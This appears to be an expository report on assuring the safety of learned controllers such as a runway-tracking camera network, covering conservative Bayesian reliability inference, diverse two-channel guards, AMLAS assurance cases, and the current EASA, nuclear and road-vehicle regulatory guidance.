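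If a safeguard such as the verifiable safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* already protects the plant, a missed alarm matters less and a false alarm mainly reduces performance.

Cheng and colleagues suggest two less drastic uses. A system that combines several sensors could give the camera less weight after an alarm. Developers could also track how often alarms occur across a fleet, because a rise may mean conditions have changed since training. An increase from 5% to 8% over many flights would be a good reason to investigate, even if developers couldn't tell which alarms were genuine.

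## How can output evidence and internal evidence support one safety case?

Engineers who assess the runway network might have a test record with no failures, some proofs, a list of the internal features that its output depends on, and an alarm rate from its monitor. For the safety case, they need to combine this evidence into one conclusion about how often the landing system will fail. One way is to express what they know about a component's design as a degree of confidence, then update that confidence as the component runs without failing.

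### Confidence before and after testing

An observer who knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure would give it only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10*n* hours without failure. Engineers usually know more than that. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to use this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference.

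Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the component has no fault that could cause a safety failure in its intended use. If it has such a fault, it fails in any given hour with some unknown probability. A standard Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to distribute the remaining probability, 1 − θ, over every possible value of this hourly failure probability, but hardly any assessor has the data to do that. The conservative method uses the distribution that gives the lowest chance of future operation without failure.

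Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all the remaining belief on a single value *q*. Let *s* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ be the chance that a faulty component gets through *n* hours without failing. The chance of another 10*n* failure-free hours is then

*R* = (θ + (1 − θ)*s*¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)*s*).

The numerator is the probability of surviving all 11*n* hours, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the first *n*. An intermediate *q* gives the lowest *R*, because a fault that caused failures every few hours would already have shown up, and one that almost never caused a failure would do little harm in the next 10*n* hours. With θ = 0.95, *R* is lowest when *s* is about 0.78, which means one failure every 4*n* hours or so. Such a fault has a 78% chance of causing no failure during the test and a 91% chance of causing one afterwards. *R* is still about 0.96, because the component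 probably has no fault.

| Confidence θ before testing | Next *n* hours | Next 10*n* hours | Next 100*n* hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0 | no floor | no floor | no floor |

If θ = 0, the formula for the next 10*n* hours reduces to *s*¹⁰, which can be arbitrarily close to zero in the worst case. For long periods, the floor falls towards θ. Testing therefore adds very little to a long-range prediction, and nearly all of the 0.96 comes from the engineers' initial 0.95.

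A less careful choice of prior can hide this. Suppose an assessor with θ = 0.5 assumes that, if there is a fault, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A faulty component would then fail on half of all demands on average. After 1,000 clean demands, the calculation gives a 99.9% chance of another 10,000, compared with 60% in the worst case, because the prior's apparent pessimism comes almost entirely from faults that would have shown up immediately.

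A single failure due to a relevant fault reduces θ to zero and invalidates the argument. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage because it matches what engineers do when a supposedly fault-free product fails. They withdraw the product, look for the fault and fix it, which creates a new product that needs a new argument.

### Deployment in stages

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to justify putting a system into service before anyone can show that it will be safe for its whole life. An aircraft system may need assurance for 10⁹ hours, but in the first year only a few copies fly, perhaps for 10⁵ hours in total. With θ = 0.95, a feasible 10⁴ hours of testing give at least a 96% chance of completing that year without a failure. If no failure occurs, that experience helps justify flying a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

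If every stage used its full allowance, total experience would grow elevenfold with each stage and pass 10⁹ hours after five. The chance of any failure during the five stages is at most 5%, provided that θ is 0.95.

The allowance is in hours of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out the effect for self-driving vehicles. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. When past operation supports *k* times as much again, the period covered is

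*t*(future) = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*(past).

For *k* = 10, one clean year supports another 2.3 years for a growing fleet, compared with ten for a fleet of constant size. In one example with *k* = 5, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years. The period covered drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. A manufacturer can avoid a sharp drop by raising production in steps.

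Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised deployment in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he objects to it when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers start with justified confidence. They agree with him that early users face more risk. They reply that the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage and then falls, which fits the British principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

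That reply needs a failure rate for the first stage. A 3.6% chance of a failure in 10⁵ hours averages about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times the aviation target for catastrophic failures. This is a worst-case figure, but the first passengers may reasonably want a lower one. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that 90% confidence that avionics software has no catastrophic fault would by itself satisfy the rule that no such failure should be expected in the life of an aircraft type. Yet few people would accept the software if, in the other 10% of cases, it failed on one flight in a hundred. Engineers therefore also need a limit on how often the software would fail if it did have a fault, though this limit could be far looser than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

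The inference also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues point out that safe driving in summer is not representative of driving in winter. If a software update can only improve safety, the earlier record still counts as evidence, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists recent methods for reusing evidence after such changes. But showing that retraining a network made nothing worse is about as hard as assessing the network from scratch.

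### A second channel that may be perfect

Another way to use confidence in a design is to apply it to a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed this idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The system's primary part runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was fault-free, and the requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary part is hard-wired and much simpler. Either part can shut down the reactor on its own.

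Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never does. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

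If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands.

Multiplying is valid here because B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. Learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on this demand. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels isn't generally valid. If 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others, each has a failure probability of 10⁻³. Even if their failures on the hard demands are unrelated, both channels fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying.

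The result holds only if each channel can make the plant safe by itself and the two share almost no machinery. "Perfect" must also mean meeting the real safety requirement, not just a written specification. A valid proof that B's software meets its specification makes perfection more likely, but the specification may be wrong.

Assessors don't know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly either, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If they see A fail in a test, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make them doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one extra term:

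P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' own probabilities and *C* is the probability that some common cause defeats both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for *C*. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

With a learned controller as channel A and a guard as channel B, shared perception can make *C* much larger. If both rely on one camera network that misses an obstacle once in 10,000 demands, *C* is at least 10⁻⁴, and improving the guard's logic can't lower that minimum. Conventional systems have this weakness too. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

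Giving the guard its own camera and network reduces what it shares with the controller, but nobody could then credibly call the guard possibly perfect. The calculation goes back to two imperfect channels, which may both be more likely to fail on the same scenes. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* extends the method to a "quasi-perfect" second channel, one whose failures are possible but extremely rare. A guard that reads a radio altimeter might meet that description, but one that has to recognise pedestrians probably could not.

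### What could justify high confidence in a network?

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments for a high θ. In the first, the same organisation has used the same process to build similar products, and none of them has shown a fault over a long life. In the second, engineers know roughly how many faults to expect before verification and what share of them verification catches. If they expect one relevant fault on average and verification catches 95%, the expected number left is 0.05, so the chance that none is left is at least 95%.

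Neither argument works well for a neural network. No organisation can cite a series of apparently fault-free camera networks, and nobody knows how to count the faults in one. Bishop and colleagues consider a zero failure probability plausible for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor for a vehicle in a controlled environment, but generally not for driving functions that depend heavily on machine learning.

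Engineers have been badly wrong about θ even for conventional systems. According to Bishop and colleagues, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong a safety assessment can be.

A weaker claim can be enough for a short trial. Suppose engineers are 80% confident that a self-driving car causes at most one accident in 100 million km, and want a 90% chance of no accident during a trial. Over a million kilometres, an accident rate within that limit adds at most about 1% to the risk, so the engineers can treat it as zero. Accident-free driving then supports about three times as much further driving. In Bishop and colleagues' example, one car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. If there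 are no accidents, these 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars.

If engineers make only the weaker claim, that the failure probability is below 10⁻³ per demand, the worst case stays at 10⁻³ even after a billion demands without a failure. They need further evidence to lower that bound, which could come from analysis of the network's internal structure as well as from more driving.

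A proof about a network's outputs supports the claim that the network satisfies one property for every input in a given set. Engineers might be 99% confident in that claim, with the remaining doubt about the verifier, rounding and the version they installed. But θ covers every relevant fault, and the ACAS Xu networks still caused collisions despite having proven properties. A closed-loop proof comes closer to what θ measures because it is about the collision itself. Confidence in that proof depends mostly on confidence in its assumptions, such as Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder always flies straight.

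A controller can be built with a limit on how steeply its output changes with its input, or with an output that can only rise as an input rises. Either property extends test results to the inputs between tests, though it adds little for camera images. It doesn't show that the reference is safe or that the plant behaves like the model. A certificate trained along with the controller supports the same kind of claim as other closed-loop proofs and, like them, leaves open whether the plant behaves like the model.

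**Interpretability findings.** Ablation or patching can support the claim that a network used runway markings on the images tested. It leaves doubt about other images, and about whether the explanation is complete. A simple calculation shows what it would take for such a finding to raise θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and an examination would discover a dangerous false cue half the time if there were one. If the examination finds nothing, θ becomes

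0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67,

and the worst-case chance of another 10*n* clean hours rises from 0.60 to 0.74. With a 90% chance of discovery, θ would reach 0.91 and the chance of another 10*n* clean hours would be 0.93. These would be useful gains. The obstacle is that nobody knows the discovery rate for a network like the runway one. Researchers could estimate it by training networks with deliberate faults and asking examiners to find them, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The calculation also ignores every fault that isn't a false cue.

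Finding a fault by internal examination is more useful evidence than finding none. If an examiner shows that the network locates the runway by a feature of one simulator's images, engineers can act on that fault without knowing how often examiners detect the faults that exist. For now, internal examination is therefore better at showing that confidence in a network is too high than at justifying high confidence.

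### An assurance case for a guarded taxiing aircraft

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages that run alongside development. Engineers define the component's role and the safety requirements it must help meet, translate these into requirements on the network, justify the data, justify the training, verify the trained network, and check that it still meets the requirements once installed. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that engineers fill in for their own system. A diagram links each claim to the claims or evidence that support it, and records the assumptions. The method is mainly for networks that engineers train on labelled examples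 before deployment.

The first two stages matter because the same error can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector that could read a sign correctly but fail to notice that it applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, so the car stops on the main carriageway. A test of sign-reading accuracy would still score that reading as correct.

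In the example of the camera-guided taxiing aircraft, a guard with its own satellite receiver brakes while the aircraft can still stop before the runway edge. The main claim might be that the aircraft leaves the runway on at most 2 in 100,000 taxi runs. This follows from Littlewood and Rushby's formula if the network brings the aircraft to the guard's limit on at most 1 in 1,000 runs, the guard has at most a 1% chance of being imperfect, and common causes add at most 1 in 100,000 to the probability of leaving the runway.

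| Claim | Part of the case | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers have identified the hazards and operating conditions | AMLAS stage 1 | Hazard analysis, incident reports | A hazard nobody listed, such as a vehicle on the runway |
| 2. If the network's errors stay within set limits, the aircraft stays clear of the guard's limit | Stage 2 | Closed-loop analysis | An aircraft that steers less well than the model |
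| 3. The images represent the operating conditions | Stage 3 | Counts by weather, light and runway, compared with the operational profile | A missing condition, such as puddles |
| 4. The network relies on the runway and its markings | Stage 4 | Copies trained from different seeds, ablation of internal features | A false cue, or copies that disagree in poor light |
| 5. The errors stay within the limits on at least 999 runs in 1,000 | Stage 5 | 3,000 clean runs, proofs for small changes to images | Failed runs, wrong labels, unrepresentative tests |
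| 6. The installed network behaves like the tested one, and engineers will notice if conditions change | Stage 6 | Tests on the aircraft's computer, activation monitor, log of interventions | Compressed weights, retraining, an unexplained rise in alarms |
| 7. The guard always stops the aircraft in time | Wider safety case | Proof of the guard's logic, code review, provoked interventions | A single guard failure, worse brakes than assumed |
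| 8. Nothing is likely to defeat the network and the guard together | Wider safety case | Review of sensors, power supplies, maintenance and requirements | A shared sensor or a shared misunderstanding |

The last two claims lie outside AMLAS, which deals with the learned component, but the safety case depends heavily on them. Without the guard, the same evidence about the network would support only a claimed rate of one runway departure in 1,000 runs.

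Claim 7 needs its own tests. A set of 3,000 taxi runs without an intervention would be good evidence for claim 5 but almost no evidence about the guard, which never had to act. To test the guard, engineers have to provoke interventions, for example by installing a deliberately defective network, as in Cofer's collision-avoidance scenarios. With θ = 0.99 for the guard and 100 successful interventions, the worst-case chance of another 1,000 successes is 99.3%. At one intervention per 1,000 runs, those 1,000 successes would cover a million runs. As before, most of the 99.3% comes from θ, so the guard has to be simple enough for engineers to justify that value. Random failures, such as a lost satellite signal, need a separate figure.

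The internal evidence is used in claims 4 and 6, neither of which supplies a number in the calculation. Claim 4 supports the step from the test runs to future ones. If the network finds the centreline by its markings, success on the tested runways is better evidence about the next runway than if the network relies on the colour of the grass. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a way to separate such doubts by considering whether the stated context is valid, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the conclusion follows from it. For claim 5, these doubts would concern the operating conditions, the labels, and the step from clean test runs to a rate in service. The same article warns that combining confidence in every part of an argument into one score depends on subjective values.

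Engineers also can't assume the rows are independent. Suppose the tests and the internal examination each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that both miss it isn't necessarily 1%, because both may use images from the same runways. If no image contains a puddle, the tests, the ablations and the monitor's thresholds can all be wrong about puddles.

An average failure probability over all runs can also hide a dangerous condition. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. For the taxiing aircraft, this would show whether most of the failures allowed under the limit of one in 1,000 runs happen at dusk. If so, engineers could forbid taxiing at dusk until they had better evidence.

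Service experience can defeat the safety case as well as strengthen it. Suppose the guard intervenes three times in the first 500 runs. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of three or more interventions would be less than 2%. At the observed rate of six in 1,000, the bound on runway departures rises to 7 in 100,000, more than three times the claimed figure, even if the guard worked every time. Engineers would have to limit operations and examine the images from before each intervention. Under AMLAS, they should then go back through the stages, perhaps adding a requirement for wet surfaces and collecting images that show them. The retrained network would need its own 3,000 clean runs, unless they could show that retraining had made nothing worse.

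## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

As of October 2026, learned controllers come mostly under general safety rules that regulators wrote for conventional systems. The documents written specifically for AI are mainly proposals, voluntary standards and commissioned research. Most of them count a guard or another limit on the outputs toward the safety case, but few accept it as the whole case. Engineers also have to show how they specified, trained and tested the component. The documents contain much less about how the finished network computes its outputs.

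### Rules, proposals and drafts in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft under the Basic Regulation, a binding EU law. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is also binding. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 to turn the act's requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

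EASA also publishes concept papers, which carry less weight. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not definitive guidance, although it can refer to the paper when setting out what it expects in a particular certification project. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. This draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the user may be remote or absent.

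The addition of reinforcement learning matters because much of the earlier guidance is about data. A controller trained this way produces its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator, so there is no set of labelled images to inspect. Engineers would presumably have to show that the simulator and the states visited in training represent service conditions.

Industry committees in Europe and the United States are jointly writing a process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) reports that it was in open consultation in 2025. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that it will become a recognised means of compliance, a method applicants can use to show that they meet a rule.

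| Document | Date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, but not definitive guidance |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal, comments closed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Consultation draft, comments closed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for 31 December 2026 | Draft |

The date and status in the last row come from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which cites the European committee's web page as of 2 October.

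The FAA is at a similarly early stage. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes both agencies' documents as initial guidance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods, not a regulation. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses.

### Evidence about data and training

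Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C, the software standard for commercial aircraft, treats testing as only one part of verification for conventional avionics. EASA's equivalent for trained components is learning assurance. In a summary for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. This evidence covers the requirements, the selection and labelling of data, robustness tests, monitoring in service, and control over which version engineers trained, tested and installed. EASA looks beyond the outputs because it considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

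According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the concept paper's objectives include quantifiable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the network is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including edge cases. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network does on new inputs than on the ones engineers used to develop it. For the pretrained runway network, the gap in mean error between training and test images was 2.8 pixels. Generalisation bounds usually concern average error, so they don't limit the error on the worst image, though the robustness objective addresses part of that problem.

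It is difficult to show that the evidence covers the whole domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into hypercubes (boxes with one dimension per condition) and checking the density of the data and the stability of the model in each. If engineers describe a landing approach by six conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, and divide each into five ranges, they get 5⁶, or 15,625, boxes. The 47,472 test images that Valentin and colleagues used would supply about three per box if they were spread evenly. If all three pass, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure probability in that box is below 63%. To lower that bound to 1%, they would need 299 passes in every box, or about 4.7 million images. With ten ranges per condition, there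 would be a million boxes, and most would contain no test images.

A full set of boxes is therefore good evidence that engineers haven't forgotten a combination of conditions, but weak evidence that the controller is reliable in any one of them. It also can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as puddles.

The draft process standard also covers the step from the trained network to the aircraft. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* describes a W-shaped process made of two V-shaped ones. Engineers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware in the second. The second V is the place to assess the effects of rounding and compressed weights.

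### How much does a guard reduce the burden?

EASA wants the assurance effort to depend on both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. For example, if an approved aviation organisation uses a software tool in its work and people fully and independently verify the tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification. If they rely on an output without checking it, they have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

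By the same reasoning, a network behind a good guard should need less evidence than one without. But EASA's example concerns tools whose outputs somebody checks in full, whereas a guard checks only whether the plant is about to leave its limits. In its summary, EASA doesn't work out how much a guard should reduce the evidence required.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-magazine article on the 2025 proposal, EASA also explains that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be and would prevent continuous learning in safety-related systems. The second limit would rule out the in-service learning that Winther and Fredriksen accept behind a guard and that Phan and colleagues built into their design. Engineers could still retrain a network offline and install it through a documented change process. They would lose some of the benefit of learning in service,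 but the evidence would apply to a known version of the network.

The classification of a system depends on the people around it as well as on its guard. EASA's AI roadmap distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user interaction or link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight |
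| 3 | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention |

The same runway network, with the same weights and average error, could be part of a Level 1 system if a pilot uses its estimate as advice, or a Level 3 system if an aircraft without a pilot uses it to land. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. On that timeline, self-steering systems would be approved well after advisory ones, but the date is Mitchell's account of EASA's expectations and not part of a rule.

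### Explanations for engineers and pilots

Issue 02 gives separate guidance on two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability is part of AI assurance and helps engineers and investigators. Operational explainability comes under human factors and helps the people using the system. In its 2026 summary, EASA describes the aim as giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires.

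A pilot using the runway network might need a warning that its current estimate is unreliable. After an incident, an investigator might need the camera image, the estimate and a record of which version of the network was running. Neither needs a complete account of the network's patch vectors. EASA also lists the limits of human comprehension among the challenges its guidance addresses, so it evidently doesn't expect anyone to understand every step of a network's computation.

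The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude almost any deep network at present. The association argues more convincingly that a system shouldn't get weaker scrutiny because it is called "AI". EASA agrees that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations, but it would accept other kinds of evidence where a full explanation isn't available.

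EASA's monitoring requirements mainly concern performance. Under the 2025 proposal, organisations would define measurable indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can trace. EASA also suggests that regulators ask how an operator detects changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Operators could do much of this by checking outputs and logging the guard's interventions. An activation monitor could add evidence of changing conditions, but its alarm rate would be only one of several indicators.

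### Does EASA call for monitoring inside the network?

Valentin and colleagues interpret the concept paper as setting three targets for monitoring: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation". They take the last to mean the internal features that the runway network computes, and present their activation monitor as a way to meet the requirement.

This reading is too strong. Valentin and colleagues write that EASA's guidance "demands" such evidence, but Issue 02 was never binding. It is also unclear what "situation representation" means. They cite human factors objectives HF-01 and HF-03 and an anticipated HF-05. The human factors part of Issue 02 covers how AI systems explain their behaviour to people, work with people and handle errors. In that context, the term more naturally means a picture of the aircraft and its surroundings that the system can share with its crew.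 A conventional program might provide this by storing the estimated position and showing it on a display, without anyone examining the network's activations.

EASA's 2026 summary doesn't mention monitoring internal representations either. Engineers could still offer an activation monitor as evidence of robustness or as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they couldn't justify it just by citing a requirement.

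### Can the plant contain the failure?

British nuclear operators have a legal duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses their safety cases using its Safety Assessment Principles, its guidance for inspectors. For computer-based safety systems, ONR looks for production excellence, meaning sound practice throughout development, and for independent confidence-building measures, which are separate checks on the finished system. The guidance already covers how engineers made a component as well as what it outputs.

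In 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on considerations for AI. It groups applications by how autonomous the AI is and how serious the consequences of its failure would be. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) builds on those categories. Adelard, a safety consultancy owned by NCC Group, wrote it as research commissioned by ONR, the British regulator. The route map is advice to ONR, not ONR policy.

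Adelard adds the question of whether anything would notice a failure. It counts a failure as detectable if conventional monitors and guards would easily catch it, or if it would be obvious to a person. An undetectable failure might be plausible but wrong, and could go unnoticed until it affected other parts of the plant. Adelard combines detectability with the effect on safety functions to grade the risk:

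| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

An error that shifts all four of the runway network's keypoints together would be hard to detect from its outputs and could significantly affect a landing, which would make it a high risk in Adelard's terms. If an independent navigation source reliably revealed such errors, the risk would fall to medium without any change to the network. An activation monitor that caught these errors might justify the same reduction, but Adelard's definition refers to conventional monitors, and a monitor that depends on the network's own layers does not clearly qualify.

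The grades leave out how often failures happen because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine for AI. It gives the example of failures on inputs unlike the training data, which can also become more or less likely when engineers update the network. Three thousand test runs without a failure would therefore not move a system to another cell of the table, but they could still be useful in the safety case, where engineers have to argue for a failure rate.

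### Four kinds of nuclear application

Adelard proposes that the industry start with less critical systems and work towards more critical ones. It describes four kinds of system, which differ mainly in how well the rest of the plant can contain a failure.

| Kind of system | Example | What engineers mainly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts need maintenance | The AI can't interfere with safety functions |
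| Safety-related, with failures the plant can acceptably bound | A component with hard limits on its outputs | The guards work and the component is reliable enough |
| Safety-related, with failures that are difficult to bound | A network whose decisions a decision tree can veto | The consequences are tolerable, for instance because the plant has a safe state |
| Safety-critical, with a constrained design | A component that acts only under effective human supervision | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and people can understand and verify the component well enough |

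For the bounded systems, assurance relies mostly on limiting the outputs. Bye's tank controller would be a good candidate for this approach. But Adelard still wants research on the data, the development process and the component's known limitations, and it treats how much guards can reduce risk as an open question. Even a system with no safety function can increase risk if it fails often or raises many false alarms, because it may put stress on operators and other equipment.

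Adelard suggests that a simpler learned component could check the controller's decisions where conventional equipment can't. If that component is a decision tree, engineers can verify it directly, but they still have to show that it receives reliable inputs and that a veto leaves the plant in a safe state.

Evidence about a component's internals matters most for safety-critical systems. Adelard expects the difficulty of assuring these systems to depend increasingly on how well people can understand, explain and verify the type of AI used. It notes that current techniques are immature, which may favour explainable models over better-performing ones. It also recognises that this approach could constrain models so strictly that they lose any advantage over conventional equipment.

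Nobody has yet settled what counts as an adequate explanation. Adelard lists defining explainability for nuclear operations as a task for future research, so a requirement for explainable AI would currently give developers little guidance on what to provide. Adelard also suggests that ONR consider replacing production excellence and independent confidence-building measures with more detailed arguments about specific properties. A proof that a controller never opens a valve beyond a certain point would fit into such an argument, even if nobody could explain the rest of the controller.

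Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is early in the first of three phases, a period of one to two years for research into gaps and challenges. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses in the second phase, and places critical systems in the third, which could take three to ten years. It advises trying methods on systems with limited control before moving to full autonomy. It also recommends case studies and sandboxes, in which regulators and developers explore a possible application before anyone asks for approval. ONR and the Environment Agency have piloted such a sandbox.

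### Safety cases for road vehicles

Two documents directly cover AI or autonomy in road vehicles, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. One is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024 to extend two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian in low sun.

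Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the vehicle. They then justify the data, verify the trained component, plan how to monitor it after release and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. These steps are similar to the stages of AMLAS, and both emphasise data and development much more than the meaning of individual activations.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety of autonomous products, including self-driving cars. It requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of that case. It also lists many hazards and design issues that the developer has to address. It doesn't set a maximum accident rate or prescribe an architecture, so a developer could rely heavily on a guard. The developer would have to defend the assumptions behind that choice, for example that the guard can detect a pedestrian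 when the main system can't.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, the measurements that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Suppose a safety case claims that the perception system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and fleet recordings show 12 misses in 40,000. If the claim were true, engineers would expect about four misses, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 1,000. They should withdraw the claim even if a guard prevented every collision, because the guard would have to act more often than the safety case assumed.

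Neither document requires developers to explain a network's internal computation, although developers could use such an explanation to support a claim about robustness. This leaves much of the judgement to assessors. Two teams could both follow UL 4600 but present very different evidence, with one relying on road tests and the other on a simple guard and a restricted route.

The National Academies' 2025 report links the lack of settled methods to a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. The researchers usually compare systems by their average performance on shared test sets, while the engineers are concerned with rare failures that cause severe harm. The report sets out a research agenda to bring the two professions together. For now, a regulator can ask for a camera network that is robust throughout its operational design domain, but no standard gives developers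 a method for proving that it is.
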